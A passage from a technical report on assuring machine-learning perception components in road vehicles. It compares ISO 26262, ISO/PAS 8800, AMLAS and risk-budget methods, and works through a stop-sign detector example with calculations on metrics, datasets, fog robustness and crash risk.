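Here $R(m,a)$ is 2 if method $m$ is highly recommended at level $a$ and 1 if it is recommended, and $C(m)$ is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the averages over the four levels, separately for verification (checking a design step against the one before, for example by inspection) and for testing.

| Situation | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
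|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A perception network has both problems at once, a combination the published table leaves out. Any method that remains applicable under both problems must also be applicable under each one separately, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can remain.

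These figures come from one research group's judgements about the 2011 edition, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Swedish automotive experts also confirmed, in workshops reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The paper singles out source code review and exhaustive coverage testing as inapplicable. Coverage testing measures how much of a program the tests have run. In a typical network, every image passes through the same multiplications, so one photograph of an empty street can run practically all the code without testing whether the network recognises stop signs.

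According to slides from the IET, a British engineering institution, the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508 agreed in July 2019 that it should at least clarify whether the standard bans AI, and prepare guidance if it does not.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki wanted standards to keep their requirements for methods but state them in terms of intent. For example, a standard could require any accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer, instead of forbidding the reuse of variable names. They also suggested partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet (2.7 m) tall, which would remove some false detections. They doubted that better training data alone could make errors rare enough for high integrity levels, so they wanted the standard to require fault tolerance, such as two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets.

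### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It covers AI in all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. According to ISO, it focuses on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

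In the specification's introduction, ISO states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would bring the risk from AI down to an acceptable level, because the uses of AI differ too much and the technology changes too fast. The specification concentrates instead on principles for a project-specific assurance argument. There is no list of approved methods that a team could work through to satisfy it.

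The specification still contains binding requirements, worded with "shall", mostly about what a team has to work out, justify and record. Richard Hawkins of the University of York, a member of the British committee that mirrors ISO's, restates many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), a worked example on traffic signs for the standards body BSI. None of the requirements he lists calls for a table of concerns and mitigations, but several are hard to meet without something very like one.

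Clause 6.7 contains a causal model, with a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause and a way to classify errors by their effect on safety. ISO uses it to derive both safety requirements and measures. In Hawkins's restatement, every refined requirement must trace back either to the rest of the vehicle, through an allocated safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a root cause or influencing factor behind a functional insufficiency and its triggering conditions. For example, a requirement to photograph stop signs in every region of the ODD would be of the second kind, because it traces back to signs missing from the training data. The concern column of the Bosch table already lists origins of this second kind.

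**Data.** Clause 11.4.3 requires developers to analyse their datasets for insufficiencies, including what causes them and whether they could violate a safety requirement. Developers must then write dataset requirements that address the insufficiencies and specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate them. The result is in effect a table of concerns and mitigations. It also records the cause of each problem and the safety requirement at stake, both of which the Bosch table lacks. Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that the links must work in both directions. A reviewer can then trace any rule about the data to the reason for it, and any safety requirement to the data that support it.

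Clause 10 covers architectural measures, such as a second sensor, and development measures, such as a different way of training. Developers must define sufficient measures to make the AI components fulfil their requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors the components still make. The Bosch table does not distinguish between these two purposes. Developers must also argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective.

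The word "combination" matters because two mitigations can fail on the same cases. Suppose a network misses 10 of 1,000 stop signs, and a map of stop junctions lacks 100 of the same 1,000. If the gaps in the map are unrelated to the network's misses, the vehicle will overlook about one sign in 1,000. But if the network mostly fails on a new design of sign, used at new junctions that the map doesn't yet contain, the vehicle could overlook all 10, and the map would not help. A table would show the same two mitigations against the same concern in both cases. Measures can also work against each other, as when adversarial training lowers resistance to natural disturbances. Arguing for each row separately would leave both problems undetected.

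**Testing.** Every test case needs pass and fail criteria. Developers must derive the cases using an appropriate combination of the methods listed in Part 6 of ISO 26262: analysis of the requirements, equivalence classes (groups of inputs that the component should treat alike), boundary values and error guessing. The new specification therefore keeps part of the old method tables, as one would expect, since boundary values and error guessing are among the black-box techniques that Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found to carry over unchanged.

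If the AI system meets a requirement for only some of its possible inputs, the team must identify the shortfall and report it to the engineers responsible for the larger system. A mitigation may therefore be partial, provided that someone handles the remaining inputs. For example, if a team reports that its detector fails at night, the vehicle's designers could exclude night driving from the ODD or add another sensor.

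Clause 14 covers operation after release, including field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining. Abbaspour and colleagues note that developers need a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and that a modified AI system needs new approval before it goes back on the road. "Continuous updating" is a single entry in the Bosch table, but under clause 14 each update requires redoing a good deal of the assurance work.

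The results all go into the assurance argument described in clause 8. The clause also covers categories of evidence and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. Annex B gives an example argument, which in ISO's August 2024 draft is a pattern for supervised learning. The pattern includes "assurance claim points", where the team separately justifies an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. The team could attach such a point to the stop-sign argument, which treats glare, rain, dirt and foliage one by one, to justify the assumption that this list is complete.

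### The annexes on gaps and measures

Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki did. The draft annex covers Part 4 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which deals with whole systems, as well as Part 6.

Annex G, on architectural and development measures, is the part of the specification most similar to the mitigation column of the Bosch table. The table below matches headings from the draft of Annex G to the safety concerns they appear to address.

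| Safety concern | Headings in the draft of Annex G |
|---|---|
| Distribution mismatch | Out-of-distribution data and its mitigation; augmentation of data |
| Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift and its mitigation; AI model modification |
| Brittleness | Robust learning |
| Unreliable confidence | Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Attention or saliency maps; interpretable latent features |
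| Misalignment | Alignment of intention |

The overlap is considerable, which fits the report by Abrecht and colleagues that the idea of safety concerns influenced the specification. Labelling and the separation of test data have no headings in the annex, presumably because they belong with the dataset life cycle in clause 11. The draft also has headings for problems that the Bosch table leaves out, such as differences between the computers used to develop a network and the one in the car.

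All eight annexes are informative, which in ISO's usage means that they contain no requirements, so no measure in Annex G is compulsory at any integrity level. A team could comply with or without saliency maps, if its argument is sound. This is the clearest difference from Part 6 of ISO 26262, where the tables are part of the requirements.

### A component that the graded tables would skip

Grading by integrity level can also leave a learned component with no special methods. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of hands-off driving on motorways, where the human driver remains responsible. In their scenario, a car is on an ordinary road that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The software mistakenly locates the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving outside the ODD. If the driver accepts, the car may leave its lane and hit something.

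The team rated the situation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the function gets the label QM and the safety methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 don't apply. Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, a hazard needs further assessment whenever both severity and controllability are above zero, however rarely the situation occurs. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a learned component labelled QM can still cause harm, and that developers should apply ISO/PAS 8800 if the SOTIF analysis finds a hazard.

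They then derive nine requirements for the software that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. The software must be right at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, and lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by five metres. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the vehicle must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The example shows how a vague instruction ("use diverse sensing") becomes testable. The numbers are only illustrative, and the paper contains no evidence that a limit of 0.80 is safe. They propose measuring the remaining risk and tightening the limits until the risk meets a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres.

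The ISO specification applies to AI if engineers could foreseeably allocate safety requirements to it, whether the AI performs a function or serves as a safety mechanism. A learned runtime monitor therefore needs its own assurance argument, just like the network it checks. The specification also covers an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, whereas ISO 21448 does not.

### What the neighbouring documents add

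Before ISO/PAS 8800, carmakers had a few pages on the subject in Annex D.2 of ISO 21448, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists under the title "Implications for Machine Learning". ISO/PAS 8800 aligns that annex with Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems. ISO describes Annex B as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, and its title in Simkin's list also mentions cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to work on the whole vehicle, for which a team can use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083.

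For industry in general, ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 in 2024. It classifies AI by what the system uses it for and by how well existing standards can show that it is safe. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and ISO notes that ISO 26262 suffices for some AI in cars. ISO/PAS 8800 uses ideas from the report but not its classes. The UKAEA (2024), Britain's fusion energy authority, notes that TR 5469 extends IEC 61508 with terms and considerations but has no rules for reaching an integrity level. Work began in May 2024 on the third part of TR 5469's multi-part successor, TS 22440. That part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2024), will contain examples of application.

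UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, with a focus on autonomous vehicles. It is built around a safety case for the whole product, and the UKAEA describes it as compatible with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 is narrower, covering the AI inside a vehicle.

### From specification to full standard

ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800, and its catalogue marks the 2024 edition as due for revision. On 10 February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two successor parts, both again as publicly available specifications. It had abandoned that version of the second part by 16 March, according to its entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026).

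On 7 October 2026, ISO registered both parts again, this time as projects for full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and a safety life cycle that do not depend on the type of AI. Later parts are to cover refinements for particular methods, including machine learning. Many full standards on the February list have a 36-month timetable, which would put publication of both parts in late 2029. Until then, carmakers and assessors have to work with the 2024 text.

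### Fixed tables or project-specific arguments?

Graded tables have the practical advantage of giving every manufacturer the same list of methods, and a supplier can estimate the cost before signing a contract. A team under time pressure can't quietly drop a method, because the assessor has the same table. Under ISO/PAS 8800, by contrast, measures must be "sufficient" and requirements "reasonable", and two competent assessors could disagree about both. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on who writes and reviews the argument.

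The argument against fixed tables is that they record accepted good practice, and machine learning has little of it so far. If a committee had written a table before researchers broke the early defences against adversarial attacks, it might have rated one of those defences "highly recommended" at level D, and carmakers would have kept using it for years. In a conference talk, *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) praise the specification because it is more than a "patch-like accommodation" of AI within a conventional approach. This is an opinion, and nobody in this debate has compared networks developed under the two approaches to see which make fewer dangerous errors.

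For the hardest concerns, the argument-based approach is nevertheless better today. A fixed table only makes sense if a method reliably reduces risk wherever people apply it, and the measures against brittleness and unreliable confidence don't do that. Runtime monitors, for example, perform so differently from one test to another that a team has to show its monitor works in its own car.

Other concerns don't need so much freedom. A team rarely has a good reason to skip measures such as keeping the frames of one video in the same dataset, or having people outside the development team create the final test data, as in Hawkins's example. A standard could require such measures for every learned component and leave project-specific arguments for the problems that need them. These rules would fit naturally in the new standard's planned parts on particular AI methods.

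## How is a table row turned into requirements and evidence?

One row of the Bosch table pairs labelling quality with labelling guidelines. An assessor cannot pass or fail a network on that row, because it doesn't specify how accurate the labels must be or how to check them. A team first has to turn the row into verifiable requirements, which evidence can show to be met or not met. The team can start from the concern about labelling quality, or start from a hazard on the road and work down to the network.

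### From concern to requirement in four steps

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start from the concern. The team, mostly from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, uses Bosch's definition of a safety concern and a later extension of Bosch's list. Its example is a driverless regional train, and within the train a track detector, a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The method has four steps:

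1. Safety, AI and railway experts select the concerns that apply. Problems with synthetic data drop out, for instance, if the team uses none.
2. They break each concern into goals specific enough to measure. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a team can measure how well the detector works in fog.
3. They write verifiable requirements for each goal. Many contain a numerical threshold. Others rest on judgement, such as approval of the network design by a set number of independent experts.
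4. They apply metrics and mitigations at the appropriate stage of the life cycle. If the detector fails a requirement, they apply a mitigation and measure again until it passes.

The results go into a table that lists the concern, the life-cycle stage, the goal, the requirement and the measure that supplies the evidence. The published extract has ten rows for only three concerns.

### The row on inaccurate labels

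The track detector learns from images in which people have marked the track. Schnitzer and colleagues worry more about systematic labelling errors than random ones, which networks tolerate fairly well. For example, one annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure.

They break the concern into three goals. G1.1 calls for a labelling process that produces accurate labels, and G1.3 for software that finds suspicious labels so that people can correct or remove them. G1.2 calls for tests of how accurate the labels are and how much errors in them matter, and it leads to two requirements. Under VR1.2.1, human inspectors must review more than $x$% of the labels. For VR1.2.2, engineers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on inaccurate ones, which they can make by altering the accurate ones. They then test both versions on new, accurately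 labelled images:

$$|P(F_{\text{acc}}) - P(F_{\text{inacc}})| \le \varepsilon$$

$P$ is each version's performance score. A suitable score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled track overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If the two versions score 0.85 and 0.83, the requirement is met with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ but not with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

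The paper gives no value for $x$ or $\varepsilon$. Seven of its ten requirements contain a threshold, and all seven are written as symbols. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the numbers to the experts on each project and list choosing thresholds as future work.

Even with numbers filled in, the two label requirements would be weaker than they look. VR1.2.1 requires inspection but doesn't limit how many errors remain. Suppose inspectors review a random fifth of the labels, find 5% of them wrong and correct those. They have met any $x$ below 20, but about 4% of all labels are probably still wrong. The difficulty of VR1.2.2 depends on how badly the engineers damage the labels, and a network will pass easily if they alter only a few. The requirements would work better together if the engineers used the inspectors' findings to decide how many errors, and of what kind, to put in the damaged set. Neither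 requirement would catch a misunderstanding that all the annotators share, because it would also affect the labels that the team takes to be accurate.

The row on synthetic data is easier to apply to published results. Its first requirement is that the detector's scores on real and synthetic images differ by no more than a threshold. A detector that Lim and colleagues tested scored 20.2 points lower on generated copies of street scenes than on the real images, so it would fail with any threshold below 20.2 points. A second requirement compares neuron activity on the two kinds of image, because similar scores do not show that the network processes both in the same way.

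A team can also complete a row by justifying why the concern can be excluded. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks because the train's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely, and the matching requirement is that experts approve this reasoning. A carmaker would find it harder to exclude attacks on stop signs, because anyone can put a sticker on one.

The method shows how well a team has dealt with each concern, but Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it does not estimate the probability of harm. For example, the labelling row does not show how having 4% of labels wrong affects the chance that a train fails to find its track.

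### Starting from the hazard

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method, which starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and works down to the learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made fragment of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

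In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. The network's bounding boxes may therefore be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Every component needs performance and robustness requirements, and these must concern outputs that matter to safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, although an accuracy score counts each as one error.

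AMLAS assumes that somebody has already worked out the right requirements for the vehicle. York's separate *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers that earlier work, from the operating context and its hazards down to the requirements for subsystems.

Schnitzer and colleagues object that AMLAS is generic, because it does not build in what researchers know about AI's weaknesses. A team could follow all six stages and never ask whether the network's confidence is reliable. The opposite risk is working through a list of concerns without knowing which could cause a crash. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) want engineers to develop the argument together with the vehicle from the start. They cite a related warning from Hobbs and colleagues that engineers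 who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. A long table of finished measures makes it tempting to work this way.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, used a third starting point for a network that estimates a battery's charge: the known sensor failure modes from ISO 26262, such as a stuck reading, and the measures against them. They assigned each measure either to the network or to a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to prevent overheating. They then turned the network's measures into three concerns and matched these with tests. This works for a battery because the charge estimate is a single number, which can go wrong in only a few ways. A camera network at a junction can fail in far more ways, and no standard lists them.

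### From missed signs to a test report

The most complete public example for a road vehicle, which Hawkins wrote for BSI, is about a network that detects stop signs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to illustrate AMLAS. The example has four levels of requirements.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
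| Component: missed signs | Detect a sign on the planned path, in its correct place, in 95% of the frames where it is within 80 m |
| Component: false signs | Report a sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames |
| Component: position | Place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position |
| Network: performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Network: robustness | The same score across set ranges of weather, lighting and sign condition |
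| Data | Images like those from the vehicle's camera; only British signs; boxes around the whole sign; equal numbers of every sign; every viable combination of conditions |

The 80 metres come from the vehicle's top speed and its braking on a poor road surface, and the 95% comes from the number of frames in which a sign must be detected for the planning software. Hawkins does not publish those calculations or the permitted number of misses. Paterson and colleagues suggest deriving that number from the performance of a careful and competent human driver.

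The engineers then train many versions of YOLO, a widely used detector, starting from a network built for an autonomous truck. They choose the version with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. As evidence of robustness, they add artificial haze to test images, and the score stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

Each step requires careful wording. For example, the BSI version of the requirement on false signs can be read as allowing a false detection in up to 99% of frames. Paterson and colleagues removed the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false detection to be less than 1% per frame.

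### One score for three requirements

The step from the three component requirements to a single score is the weakest part of the example. To calculate average precision, engineers sort the detections by confidence and work down the list. At each point they record recall, the share of real signs found so far, and precision, the share of detections so far that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the classes. With stop signs as the only class, mAP equals average precision.

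A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by more than a set IoU, commonly 0.5. Hawkins doesn't specify the limit. With a limit of 0.5, each of these imaginary detectors meets the requirement of 0.90 but breaks one of the requirements it is meant to represent:

| Detector | mAP | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of signs and never reports a false one | 0.90 | It misses 10% of frames, and the limit is 5%. |
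| Finds every sign with confidence above 0.6, but also reports a false sign with confidence 0.5 in every empty frame | 1.00 | If the vehicle accepts detections from 0.5 upwards, it receives a false sign in every empty frame. |
| Finds every sign, but draws each box 28% too narrow and too short | 1.00 | If the vehicle judges distance by size, a sign 80 m away appears to be 111 m away. |

The second detector gets a perfect score because average precision ignores false detections that rank below all the correct ones.

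Hawkins requires engineers to justify the mAP limit of 0.90. They should calculate distances from video and show that an overlap poor enough to violate this limit also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that a detector with accurate positions also gets a good score, but the safety case must show the converse, that a detector with a good score has accurate positions.

In York's own guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. A simple remedy is to measure missed signs, false signs and position errors separately, at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use. Paterson and colleagues already suggest comparing candidate networks on missed and false signs separately.

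### From frames to signs

The vehicle-level requirement is expressed in missed signs, but the component requirement is expressed in frames. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames a second. If the network missed each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of missing all 173 would be $0.05^{173}$, or practically zero.

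But misses in neighbouring frames tend to be correlated. At the other extreme, the network could detect 95% of signs in every frame and the remaining 5% in none. Over many signs, it would still be right in 95% of frames.

Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss at most one. A network that meets the frame requirement could miss from zero to ten signs. Meeting that requirement therefore doesn't show whether the vehicle is safe enough, and a team would have to measure on video how the missed frames cluster. The team could also write the requirement in terms of signs, for instance that the network must detect at least 99.5% of signs in enough frames, and early enough, for the car to stop.

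Counting frames also gives too much weight to easy ones. For *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded German traffic signs from a moving car and got between about 5 and 250 images of each, depending partly on the car's speed. They kept 30 images per sign so that slow traffic would not fill the dataset with near-copies. If a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and then queues in front of it for a minute, the wait adds 1,800 easy frames. The network could then miss nearly 100 frames of the approach, or about 45 metres of driving, and still be right in 95% of frames.

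The limit on false signs has a similar problem. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so a rate just under 1% would allow more than 1,000 false stop signs an hour. Waiting for three detections in a row would reduce the vehicle's false reactions to about one every nine hours only if the errors were independent, and an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next two.

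### More combinations than images

The robustness requirement covers four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare conditions, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obscuration and three of damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data must include every viable combination, and Hawkins explains that this applies to all classes of sign. With 43 classes, there are 74,304 combinations before the team removes those that cannot occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images, so it could include an image of every viable combination only if at least roughly 30% of the combinations were impossible.

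The real coverage is probably much worse. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but the description matches the German benchmark published by Stallkamp and colleagues, which has 51,840 images in 43 classes. If this is the dataset, it has 30 images of each physical sign, so it shows only 1,728 signs, about 40 per class. (By coincidence, 1,728 is also the number of combinations for a single class.) The weather and light hardly change while a car drives past a sign, so each class would cover at most around 40 combinations of the two. The recordings also come from about ten hours of daytime driving in March, October and November, so the "dark" third of the combinations would be empty.

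The benchmark would also be an odd choice for training a detector. Each image is a close crop of a single sign, according to the benchmark's publisher, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum. This suits a network that only has to name the sign, but a detector must find it in a whole street scene. The separate detection set, which the institute describes in *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has only 900 images.

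Hawkins's engineers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If they chose these at random from a dataset with 30 images per sign, the chance that a given sign had no image in the test set would be $0.8^{30}$, about 0.1%. Almost every sign would then appear in both training and testing, and the test scores would be too high. Stallkamp and colleagues prevented this by keeping all the images of a sign in the same set. In the BSI example, a separate verification set from people outside the development team provides some protection.

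The engineers found too few images with heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. If they had started from the concern about synthetic data, they would also have compared the network's scores on real and synthetic rain.

A more realistic requirement would be to cover every pair of conditions, only 183 per class, and have experts add the worst combinations of three or more. Hawkins's experts chose one such case for verification, an obscured sign in fog and low light.

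### German images for British roads

The vehicle in the example drives in Britain, but the images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera from the vehicle's. Hawkins accepts this camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. The engineers remove images of signs that do not exist in Britain.

The data requirements call for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, but the reported checks only merge some rare wildlife signs and reduce the number of speed signs. Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones. For example, the seven speed signs that *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) took from the German benchmark range from 30 to 120 km/h and do not include 40, a common British limit.

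This problem affects stop signs less because they look much the same in both countries. But their surroundings differ, since British traffic keeps to the left and most signs stand on the other side of the road. A network may learn from the background, but none of the five data requirements covers it. A test on British video would show whether this matters, and it would need far fewer images than training.

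### What a haze level of 0.5 means

The haze test uses DeepCert, a tool that Paterson and colleagues developed to find out how much of a realistic disturbance a network can withstand. It blends every pixel $x$ with a single fog colour $C$:

$$x' = (1-h)\,x + h\,C$$

The haze level $h$ is 0 for the original image and 1 for an image that is entirely the fog colour. At 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its original colour and the fog colour. The tool searches for the lowest haze level at which the network makes an error, halving the search interval at each step.

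A requirement should name the disturbance, because which of two networks is more robust can depend on it. In the original experiments, one network withstood haze up to 0.62 in one image of a speed sign, while a second withstood only 0.53. But the second was more robust when measured by the smallest harmful change to individual pixels.

DeepCert can also prove that no haze below a given level changes a network's answer, but Paterson and colleagues did this only for their two smallest networks, on 30 images each. The journal version of the stop-sign example states that a detector's bounding boxes need a separate method. It also calls the haze curve an "illustrative example", so the figure of 0.5 shows what the evidence would look like and isn't a finding about a real detector.

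A haze level is not a visibility in metres, and the robustness requirement names neither, only "low", "med" and "high" fog. A simple model of fog can connect them. If light from an object fades exponentially with distance, and visibility $V$ is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the haze level at distance $d$ is

$$h = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the haze at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign, or 1.7 seconds away at 50 km/h. The test therefore supports the 80-metre requirement only in light fog. The team would have to exclude thicker fog from the ODD, an option Hawkins mentions, or make the car slow down in it.

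The stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The example includes no measurements of drivers, but they would not be hard to get. Stallkamp and colleagues had 32 people classify the benchmark's test images and compared their results with those of the algorithms, and a team could do the same with foggy scenes.

### Concerns covered and left out

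Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through the process and notes that it does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. Comparing the example with the nine Bosch concerns shows what a team would still have to add.

| Bosch concern | What the example does about it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution mismatch | Requirements on camera, signs and conditions | Partly; the roads are German |
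| Distributional shift over time | Rejects images from a visibly damaged camera | Hardly |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Nothing | No |
| Rare critical situations | Adds extreme conditions and difficult combinations to the verification data | Partly |
| Unreliable confidence | Nothing | No |
| Brittleness | Sets ranges for weather, light and damage, and tests haze | Partly; no deliberate attacks |
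| Separation of test data | Uses three datasets and independent verification | Mostly; the rule for splitting frames is missing |
| Labelling quality | Trains the labelling staff and checks samples | Mostly; no limit on errors |
| Metrics that ignore safety | Counts only signs on the planned path within 80 m | Partly; the mAP requirement drops both limits |

Paterson and colleagues add a deployment stage with monitoring, which would help with changes over time. Neither version has a requirement that addresses opacity or unreliable confidence. This supports the objection that a method starting from hazards can miss known weaknesses of neural networks.

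A team could fill such a gap by running the concern-based steps inside AMLAS. For unreliable confidence, the goal might be that the planning software can rely on a confident detection in any fog within the ODD. The verifiable requirement could be that, at each fog level, at least $c$% of the detections with a confidence above 0.9 are real stop signs. The evidence would be a calibration test on foggy video from British roads. If the test failed, the mitigation could be temperature scaling or a slower approach to junctions. The team would need the hazard analysis to set $c$, because the table alone doesn't show what the car does after a confident false detection.

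## When is a concern mitigated enough?

A team can check a requirement once it contains a number, but someone has to choose that number. Willers and colleagues concede that engineers often cannot derive a safe threshold analytically, and that it is still an open question when a concern is sufficiently mitigated. They hope that standards committees will collect experience and agree on thresholds. In the stop-sign example, the 80 metres can be justified by braking distance, but the score of 0.90 has no comparable justification.

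A more principled approach starts from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and calculates how much of it each component may use up.

### Dividing up the permitted risk

BMW used this method for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with simplified numbers. The system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers, by some safety factor. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of comparable traffic, so the system's limit is below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour.

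The team then gives each dangerous scenario a share of the permitted risk. For short events, the risk is a product of four factors:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is how often the scenario occurs, $p_b$ the probability that the vehicle reacts wrongly, $p_c$ the probability that a collision follows, and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes the injury in question.

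In one scenario, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane and the car ahead steers around it. This happens once every 50 hours, a car that fails to react always hits the obstacle, and 10% of the collisions are fatal. If the team allows this scenario $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour, $p_b$ can be at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one failure in two million encounters.

Some scenarios need no target. A tree falling just in front of the car is so rare that the team accepts the risk without a countermeasure. If automatic lane changes would need an unrealistically low failure rate, the team can drop that function.

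ISO 26262 is much less specific for the stopped vehicle. Its lookup table leads to integrity level B, which prescribes development methods but no failure rate for perception. Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO 21448 for recommending a breakdown of the permitted risk without explaining how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming somebody has already done it.

Teams choose this scenario's share, $10^{-9}$, because the formula does not set it. Werling and colleagues expect teams to move shares between scenarios when one proves harder than expected. The total limits these changes, which is an advantage over choosing each threshold separately.

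### From a crash to a missed frame

The limit of one failure in two million applies to the whole car. Salay and colleagues extend the calculation to single frames from one lidar detector, for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames a second. The tracking software loses the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case a crash becomes unavoidable after another five frames without braking. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach of at most 55.

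They measured the miss rate on frames with a vehicle ahead, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to be cautious.

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Cautious miss rate | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

The chance of a crash is about 1 in 10,000 per approach, weighted by how common each kind of scene is. Salay and colleagues assume an approach every 500 metres, which gives one crash per 5,000 km. This is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit because they count every sequence of 14 misses as a crash, but no manufacturer could use it to justify releasing a car.

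Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk because the team had only 67 such frames, even though the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them than in other scenes. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5% miss rate, the calculated crash rate would have been almost nine times lower with no change to the detector. Failing to meet a target can therefore mean that the network is too weak or that the test was too small, and these problems need different fixes.

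The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent of the last. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses such a vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If the detector kept missing one stopped vehicle in 1,000, the crash risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated figure. This assumption is the weakest step in estimating crash risk from missed frames, and lowering the average miss rate would not fix it.

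The list of scenarios can be incomplete too. Salay and colleagues suggest using an American classification that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and reserving some risk for the other 0.6%. But the classification describes crashes by human drivers, and automated vehicles may crash in other ways.

### How far a test fleet must drive

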